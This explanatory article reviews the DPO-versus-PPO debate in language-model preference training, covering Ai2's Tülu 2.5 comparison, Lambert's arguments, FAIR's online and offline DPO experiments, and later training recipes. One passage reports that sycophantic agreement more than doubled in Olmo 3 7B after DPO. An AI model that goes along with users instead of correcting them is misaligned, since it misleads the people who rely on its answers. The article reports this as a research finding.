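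Twelve of the 17 reward models came from the same line of models as the policy and were trained on similar prompts. Nine of these had benchmark scores from about 50 to 69, yet every policy trained with them scored between 59.5 and 60.7. The other three had benchmark scores of 42 or less and produced worse policies. The policy trained with the lowest-scoring one, at 6.1, fell to 38.0. PPO seems to require a good enough reward model but to benefit little from a better one.

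The one large exception was a group of three reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They had the highest benchmark scores of the 17 and the best results in best-of-16, but the policies trained with them reached only 54.5 to 56.4. Malik and colleagues conclude that a reward model for PPO should come from the same model lineage as the policy. A mismatch in lineage cannot explain the disappointing results in the 2024 comparison, where all the reward models came from Tülu 2.

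In the same experiments, Tülu 3 8B trained with DPO on the preference data scored 60.3. Only two of the nine PPO runs with good reward models beat it, by at most 0.4 points, even though Malik and colleagues reported each PPO run's best checkpoint across several settings.

### Changing the prompts

Ivison and colleagues also tested how much PPO gains from unlabelled prompts chosen for a particular goal, starting with mathematics. They compared random UltraFeedback prompts with mathematics prompts mined from several collections and with questions from the GSM8K training set. With the GSM8K questions and a 70B reward model, GSM8K test accuracy rose from the SFT model's 46% to 62%. The same kind of policy had reached 58% with the full set of UltraFeedback prompts, so the targeted prompts may have added only about four points, and they came from the same source as the test.

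The new prompts did not improve results with the weaker reward models. With the 13B UltraFeedback reward model, both sets of mathematics prompts gave worse results than ordinary UltraFeedback prompts. The team thinks this reward model generalised poorly to questions unlike those it had trained on. Unlabelled prompts help only if the reward model can judge the answers.

To improve the model more generally, the team mixed UltraFeedback prompts with 20,000 on mathematics and 20,000 on coding, then sampled 60,908 from the pool. The overall average score fell by 0.3 to 0.7 points with all four reward models. Ivison and colleagues think that UltraFeedback was already diverse enough and that the new mixture reduced training on other tasks.

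They therefore recommend UltraFeedback, PPO and a large reward model, with extra prompts only for a developer who cares about one particular skill. Their best 13B model followed this recipe without the extra prompts. Ai2 released that model and the others from the study as Tülu 2.5, along with the reward models, value models and datasets, in its *tulu v25 suite*.

### Fresh answers and training time

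Generating answers took more than 95% of PPO's training time. To speed up generation, the team generated answers to 512 prompts at once instead of 64, while still updating the policy on 64 answers at a time. The eighth update in each batch therefore used answers that the policy had generated seven updates earlier.

At first this made training badly unstable. PPO also needs token probabilities and value estimates for each answer, and these too were out of date because the team computed them only once per batch. Recomputing them before every update fixed the problem. Training then took 12 hours instead of 60, and the average fell from 61.7 to 61.1. Sampling four answers per prompt, in batches of 256 prompts, recovered half of that drop but took 32 hours.

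Ivison and colleagues conclude that PPO needs fully fresh answers to get "the extra mile". A drop of 0.6 points between single runs is weak support for this, because two reports of the default setup differ by half a point without explanation. The comparison is also a mild test of online training, since even the stale answers came from a recent version of the policy, while DPO's answers came from other models.

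The 12-hour PPO run scored 61.1, level with DPO on UltraFeedback, which scored 61.0 after about 9 hours of training. The standard PPO run, which outscored DPO, took about three days, plus ten hours to train the reward model. Together, that is roughly nine times as long as DPO, if both used the same number of chips. The team matched the labelled data but did not try to match the computation, so the comparison does not show which method is better for a fixed amount of computation.

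Three of the five datasets were cut to 60,908 pairs for the comparison with PPO. In earlier runs, DPO trained on the full versions of these three beat PPO trained on the smaller versions by 57.8 to 57.3 on StackExchange, 58.1 to 57.9 on HH-RLHF and 59.2 to 58.7 on Nectar. These gaps are small, and PPO might also have improved with more data. Still, a developer with plenty of labelled pairs and limited computing time could reasonably have chosen DPO on this evidence.

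### A second base model

The team repeated part of the comparison on Llama 3 8B, after SFT on the Tülu 2 data and with the same settings as before. The published text says that DPO performed better than PPO, and lists this among trends similar to those in the other experiments. But in the table beside it, DPO scored 64.1, PPO with an 8B reward model 64.9, and PPO with a 70B reward model 65.8. Since PPO had also outperformed DPO in the other experiments, the sentence is probably an error left over from the preprint. However, Lambert wrote at the time, in Interconnects' *RLHF roundup*, that PPO had been less successful on other base models than on Llama 2.

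With the 8B reward model, PPO's lead came entirely from instruction following, where the score rose from 50.4 to 56.0. Across the other five categories, PPO was slightly behind. With the 70B reward model, PPO showed a clearer gain in reasoning, scoring 60.8 to DPO's 56.2. Mixed prompts did far more harm here than on Llama 2. With the same 70B reward model, they cut the reasoning score to 40.6 and the overall average to 58.9, below the SFT model's average of 61.3. The team did not investigate this drop or try a base model from outside the Llama family.

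## Lambert's arguments about DPO, set against later evidence

In December 2023, two weeks after announcing Tülu 2, Lambert published *Do we need RL for RLHF?* on Interconnects, a post about a Twitter argument over DPO. Most of his later positions on DPO and PPO originated in this post or the one on Tülu 2. Most of the experiments that could test them came in 2024 and 2025.

### Data or algorithm

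Lambert's main claim in December 2023 was that data, tooling and evaluation limited open RLHF more than the choice of algorithm, such as DPO or PPO, did. He wrote that Zephyr and Tülu 2 had succeeded because of their data and training settings. Two early results favoured reinforcement learning. The developers of Starling, a 7B chat model, saw no significant gain from DPO in a preliminary experiment and chose a model trained with an online method. Nvidia had reported a slight edge for PPO on its HelpSteer data. Lambert thought neither result was conclusive. Starling's starting model had already gone through a kind of offline preference training, and Nvidia's learning rate was 18 times Zephyr's.

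He repeated the claim in Interconnects in June 2024. TRL, a popular open training library, had seven loss functions for DPO alone by then, but he wrote that such variants normally differ less than popular datasets do. The Ai2 comparison supports him in that the gap between its best and worst datasets was much larger than the gap between PPO and DPO. But few developers would knowingly choose the worst dataset. UltraFeedback beat Nectar, the next best dataset, by 1.8 points, and PPO beat DPO on UltraFeedback by 1.2, so for a developer with sensible options, the choice of dataset mattered about as much as the choice of algorithm.

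Later work at Ai2 showed that the data could be much improved. Tülu 3 (November 2024), with Lambert as first author, used an extended version of the UltraFeedback method, in which 22 models answered the prompts and GPT-4o judged the answers. Lambert says the project's experiments showed that DPO works better when some of the answers come from the model being trained, because the loss then acts on text that the model is likely to produce.

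Geng and Lambert (2026), in *Research in the Wild*, a talk given in July, describe an experiment from the "delta learning" project, which tested whether the answers had to be good at all. The experiment used Tülu 3 8B, which scored 76.0% on GSM8K. Training it to imitate answers from a 3B Llama model that scored 75.7% lowered its score to 70.3%, and imitating a 1B model that scored 44.4% lowered it to 46.4%. But DPO with the 3B model's answers as chosen and the 1B model's as rejected raised the score to 81.5%. They hypothesize that the gap in quality within a pair matters more than the quality of the better answer.

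This fits the 2024 finding that pairs built from weak models' answers worked about as well as pairs from strong ones. It fits less well with Ivison and colleagues' inference that GPT-4's judgement was what mattered, because the simplest delta learning recipe has no judge and always marks the larger model's answer as chosen.

The experiment supports Lambert's emphasis on data but limits his claim about algorithms. SFT on the 3B model's answers made the student worse, while DPO with those answers as half of each preference pair made it better. The choice between imitation and preference training can therefore matter a great deal, even if the choice between DPO and PPO matters little.

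Ai2 used delta learning in Olmo 3, its flagship open model family, released in November 2025. According to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), the DPO data had 125,000 delta learning pairs, 125,000 pairs judged by GPT-4.1 and 10,000 pairs from longer conversations. The same paper reports that the rate of sycophantic agreement, in which a model goes along with a user instead of correcting them, more than doubled in Olmo 3 7B after DPO, and that later reinforcement learning did not remove it. Training on the delta learning pairs alone produced more sycophantic agreement than training on the GPT-judged pairs alone.

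Geng and Lambert list other problems that seldom come up in research papers. Models introduced themselves as ChatGPT, DeepSeek or Qwen. Some scored better on hallucination tests but seemed to hallucinate more in use. One SFT model could score lower than another but be much better after DPO. This is a reason for caution about the 2024 comparison, since nearly all of its runs began from the same SFT model. These problems support the part of Lambert's claim that concerned evaluation.

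### A separate reward model and fresh answers

Lambert was less sure whether DPO loses something by learning the reward and the policy at once. In Interconnects in November 2023, he wrote that many experts saw this as a fundamental limitation. Two weeks later he ranked six open questions about DPO. The first was whether training the reward model separately is important for stable RLHF at scale, as the practice of leading labs suggested. The last was how DPO makes up for lacking the feedback a model gets when its own answers are scored during training.

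Raj Ammanabrolu, a professor with long experience of RLHF, restarted the argument on 21 November. Lambert summarised him as calling DPO "not well suited to initial RLHF training on real data" because it has neither exploration nor a reward. Three days later Eric Mitchell, a co-author of DPO, defended the method with a page of modifications to its loss, but he was answering a different criticism. Google DeepMind researchers had objected in a paper that DPO still assumes a single score per answer can stand in for pairwise preferences, and they proposed an alternative loss, IPO, which also curbs overfitting. On 27 November Rafael Rafailov, another DPO co-author, set out the intuitions behind the method and the experiments that researchers would need to run in the open before calling either algorithm better. Archit Sharma, also a co-author, then compared DPO, IPO and a version that allows for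 mislabelled pairs, and found similar win rates. None of this settled Ammanabrolu's point about exploration, since all three losses train on a fixed dataset.

In his May 2024 lecture at Stanford, Lambert said that the comparison of DPO with PPO was "not really online vs offline RL", though he called this part "more muddled". He attributed the difference to the update rules. A month later he noted that everyone was recommending online versions of DPO, but that these had not yet produced meaningfully better models.

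In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) examined the effect of the loss separately from the effect of where the answers came from. The team, mostly at Meta's research lab FAIR, compared DPO with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a variant of PPO. GRPO samples several answers to a prompt and compares each one's reward with the group average, so it needs no value model.

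Every run started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and used answers the model itself had written. For mathematics, a program checked the final answers, and DPO trained on one correct and one incorrect answer to each problem. For ordinary chat requests, the reward model Athene-RM-8B scored the answers, and DPO trained on the best and the worst. The team varied how often the copy of the model that wrote the answers received the latest weights. Online runs refreshed it after every update, "semi-online" runs after 5 to 100 updates, and offline runs never. In the table, the mathematics and chat columns come from separate runs, and GPT-4o judged the two chat benchmarks.

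| Method | Updates between refreshes | Math500 | NuminaMath | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | 47.4 | 33.9 | 32.0 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | No refresh | 53.7 | 36.4 | 39.4 | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO | 100 | 58.9 | 39.3 | – | – |
| Semi-online DPO | 10 | 57.2 | 39.4 | 61.1 | 43.0 |
| Semi-online DPO | 5 | – | – | 58.5 | 49.8 |
| Online DPO | 1 | 58.7 | 39.6 | 62.8 | 50.4 |
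| GRPO | 1 | 58.1 | 38.8 | 59.1 | 54.3 |

Online DPO beat offline DPO by 5 points on Math500 and 23 on AlpacaEval 2, with the same loss and source of rewards. GRPO was within a point of online DPO on the mathematics tests in the table. With GPT-4o as the judge, online DPO scored higher on one chat benchmark and GRPO on the other. With an older GPT-4 judge, online DPO scored higher on both.

This is strong evidence against Lambert's 2024 remark. Ammanabrolu's complaint about exploration holds up well, but it applies to DPO on a fixed dataset, not to the DPO loss itself. Refreshing the answers only every 10 updates did little harm on most of the tests, and every 100 was fine for mathematics, although the team found that interval too unstable for chat.

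Online DPO loses much of DPO's appeal because it has to generate answers throughout training and needs something to score them. The experiment also provides little evidence about doing without a reward model, because the offline chat run used Athene's scores too. Lanchantin and colleagues tested only one starting model, and their chat runs went through the same 1,000 prompts dozens of times. The reward model favoured long answers, and answers grew longer during online training. AlpacaEval 2's length correction removes only some of the advantage that longer answers get.

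On the value of a separate reward model, the best evidence so far is theoretical. Shi, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, dropped the usual assumption that both models are flexible enough to represent the right solution. They judged each policy by its true reward minus the KL penalty. With unlimited data, the result depends on which model is too limited:

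| | Reward model can represent the true reward | Reward model cannot |
|---|---|---|
| **Policy can represent the optimum** | Equal | DPO at least as good |
| **Policy cannot** | RLHF at least as good | Either can win |

Here RLHF means training a reward model and then a policy. If only the policy is too limited, online DPO, which trains on fresh samples, can still do worse than RLHF. If the reward model and the policy are too limited in exactly the same way, ordinary DPO and RLHF perform equally well, and online DPO can beat both.

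Shi and colleagues find that a separate reward model has a further advantage when data is limited. The reward model only has to score complete answers, while a DPO policy sets probabilities token by token, so at each token it must also learn how much reward the rest of the answer is likely to add, a more complicated function. They prove the advantage for a toy task with two-token answers, in which only $k$ of $d$ features affect the reward. With $n$ preference pairs, the reward model's error can shrink like $k\log d/n$, while DPO's error is at least of order $d/n$, which is much larger if few features matter.

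However, the reward model achieves that rate only with a fitting method that is hard to compute. The practical alternative has a guaranteed error of order $\sqrt{k\log d/n}$. The lower bound for DPO applies once $n$ is around $d^2$ or more, where this guarantee is no better than $d/n$. The proof therefore does not show that a method developers could easily run would outperform DPO.

Small experiments with GPT-2 Large, a 774-million-parameter model, agreed with the theory. RLHF beat online DPO when the team froze half of the policy's layers and gave RLHF a perfect reward model, but DPO won when the policy was fully trainable and the reward model was weak. In a separate test with 1,000 to 9,000 pairs, a reward model learned the preferences better than DPO did when data was scarce. Shi and colleagues also cite the Ai2 comparison as a case of RLHF winning with a good reward model. That reading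 is fair, but nobody has measured how limited a 13B policy or its reward model is, so the opposite result could also have fit the theory.

### "Well more than 5% on average"

Ai2 built its own PPO code partly because people in industry had told Lambert off the record that PPO could outperform DPO by "well more than 5% on average", as he wrote in Interconnects in June 2024. The team's own comparison gave PPO a lead of only about one point.

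The testimony is hard to evaluate because Lambert gave no model, dataset or test suite for the 5% figure, which could mean percentage points or a relative gain. The speakers may also have come mostly from companies that had already made PPO work. Not all companies rejected DPO, since Meta reported using both PPO and DPO for Llama 3, along with SFT and rejection sampling. In rejection sampling, a model generates many answers and then trains on those that a reward model scores highest.

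Lambert's first explanation was the choice of tests, and the FAIR results show how much that can matter. Online DPO on chat requests alone raised the AlpacaEval 2 score from 32.0 to 62.8 but lowered the Math500 score from 47.4 to 35.0. A company that tested mainly chat would therefore see a much larger gain than one that averaged over many skills. In the Ai2 comparison, too, PPO's lead was several times larger on AlpacaEval 2 than overall.

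Another possibility is that open developers had worse tools. Lambert wrote that prominent friends in the field considered the open software for large-scale RLHF largely broken. If poor software had masked a large advantage for PPO at Ai2, that advantage should have begun to appear in later runs. But PPO did little or no better than DPO in the RewardBench 2 experiments of 2025, which used a newer base model and newer data. This is evidence against the explanation for 8B models, though it is weak evidence about the much larger models that companies train.

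Open developers also had far less preference data. In May 2024 Lambert counted HH-RLHF, UltraFeedback and Nectar as the three main public datasets. He had earlier estimated that data broad enough for a general reward model would cost millions of dollars. Companies also collect new comparisons as their models improve. In his July 2024 slides, Lambert listed the neglect of simple baselines such as rejection sampling and the small size of preference datasets among the things holding open models back. Ai2 could not test the explanation about data because it had no dataset like the companies' to train on.

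The testimony is most believable if it compares PPO trained on fresh answers with DPO trained on old ones, judged largely on chat. FAIR found gaps well above 5 points under those conditions, though it used GRPO instead of PPO. Such gaps would not show that PPO has the better update rule.

Lambert first said in the May lecture that PPO gave the best model, and that the team did not know why. He marked the results as not final, and by "best" he meant the highest average score. In June he described the same PPO models as "extremely yappy and a little unhinged" and warned against trusting their AlpacaEval scores. The FAIR experiments suggest that fresh answers explain much of PPO's advantage, although the 2024 runs did not isolate their effect.

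### The forecasts of November 2023

When Tülu 2 came out, Lambert expected DPO to suit different scales, tasks and datasets from PPO, and wrote in Interconnects that clear results would show this in 6 to 12 months. The Ai2 comparison appeared seven months later and, contrary to his expectation, DPO did not outperform PPO on any dataset. There was no clear answer about online and offline training until 2025.

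He also predicted that an algorithm designed for language models would replace PPO, and that a variant with extra terms in its loss would replace DPO. He was largely right about PPO. GRPO spread quickly after DeepSeek used it to train its reasoning model R1, though it keeps PPO's clipped updates and is more a simplification than a new invention. DPO has lasted better, and the original idea is still in use, although researchers have proposed dozens of changes to its loss and some developers have adopted one.

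The larger change was in the reward. Tülu 3 introduced the name reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) for training in which a program checks the answer, for example by comparing a number or running code. This training needs no reward model, and therefore none of the preference data on which the DPO debate had centred. Lambert came close to this idea in December 2023, when he asked whether DPO could learn from scores such as the results of running code. He wrote that if it could not, the field would always need reinforcement learning. FAIR's mathematics runs suggest that DPO can learn from such scores.

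Ai2 added RLVR to its recipes and kept DPO. Tülu 3 and Olmo 2 both used SFT, then DPO, then RLVR. *Olmo 3* (2025) uses the same order for its reasoning and chat models, with a separate experimental line that applies reinforcement learning directly to the base model. *WildTrace* (2026) reran the chat recipe at 7B with one epoch of DPO followed by 450 steps of GRPO. Most of the effort has moved to the reinforcement learning stage. In *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*, Lambert (2026) reports that reinforcement learning of the 32B reasoning model for Olmo 3.1, a December 2025 update, took about 28 days on 224 GPUs, and that scores were still rising when the team had to stop.

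Other open developers combine the methods too, though not always in that order. *Represented but misread* (2026) lists the training stages of the Swiss model Apertus 1.5 as SFT, reinforcement learning, DPO and a final alignment stage. Lambert notes that Liquid AI trained LFM2 on partly fresh data with a version of DPO that corrects for answer length, then applied RLVR. Nvidia trained Nemotron 3 with DPO and a second loss in a single offline stage.

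In the same 2026 lecture, Lambert calls DPO "one of the interchangeable optimizers" in a longer process of training and feedback. He also says that it leads to a solid model "but not to the best model", and that most labs have the engineers to use a method with a higher peak. He thinks DPO helps most in recipes like Olmo's, where the training data comes from many different teacher models, and may help less in cleaner ones. He now attributes DPO's "slightly lower performance ceiling" to its fixed dataset, which is closer to FAIR's findings than his 2024 remark was.

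In his March 2026 talk, Lambert says DPO achieves "~80% or more of the final performance". He does not say how he arrived at this figure. If it means the share of the improvement over the starting model, the Ai2 comparison gives almost the same figure, since DPO on UltraFeedback gained 4.2 points and PPO 5.4. In FAIR's experiments, however, offline DPO achieved only 56% of online DPO's gain on Math500 and 24% on AlpacaEval 2. The 80% looks like a reasonable guide to average scores in Ai2's setting, but too high for chat quality when a developer can run online training.

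By late 2026 neither Ai2 nor Lambert was paying much attention to the choice between DPO and PPO. Ai2's releases that November and December included Olmicro, a set of five small models for studying how abilities develop, and a 4B research agent trained entirely in simulated search environments, described in *Introducing DR Tulu 2*. When he left Ai2, Lambert wrote that fully open post-training recipes were about as far behind as they had ever been. In *My recent talks on the state of post-training & open models* (2026), he lists six neglected research questions. They include how to build open environments for reinforcement learning and how its results scale with computation, but not the choice between DPO and PPO.
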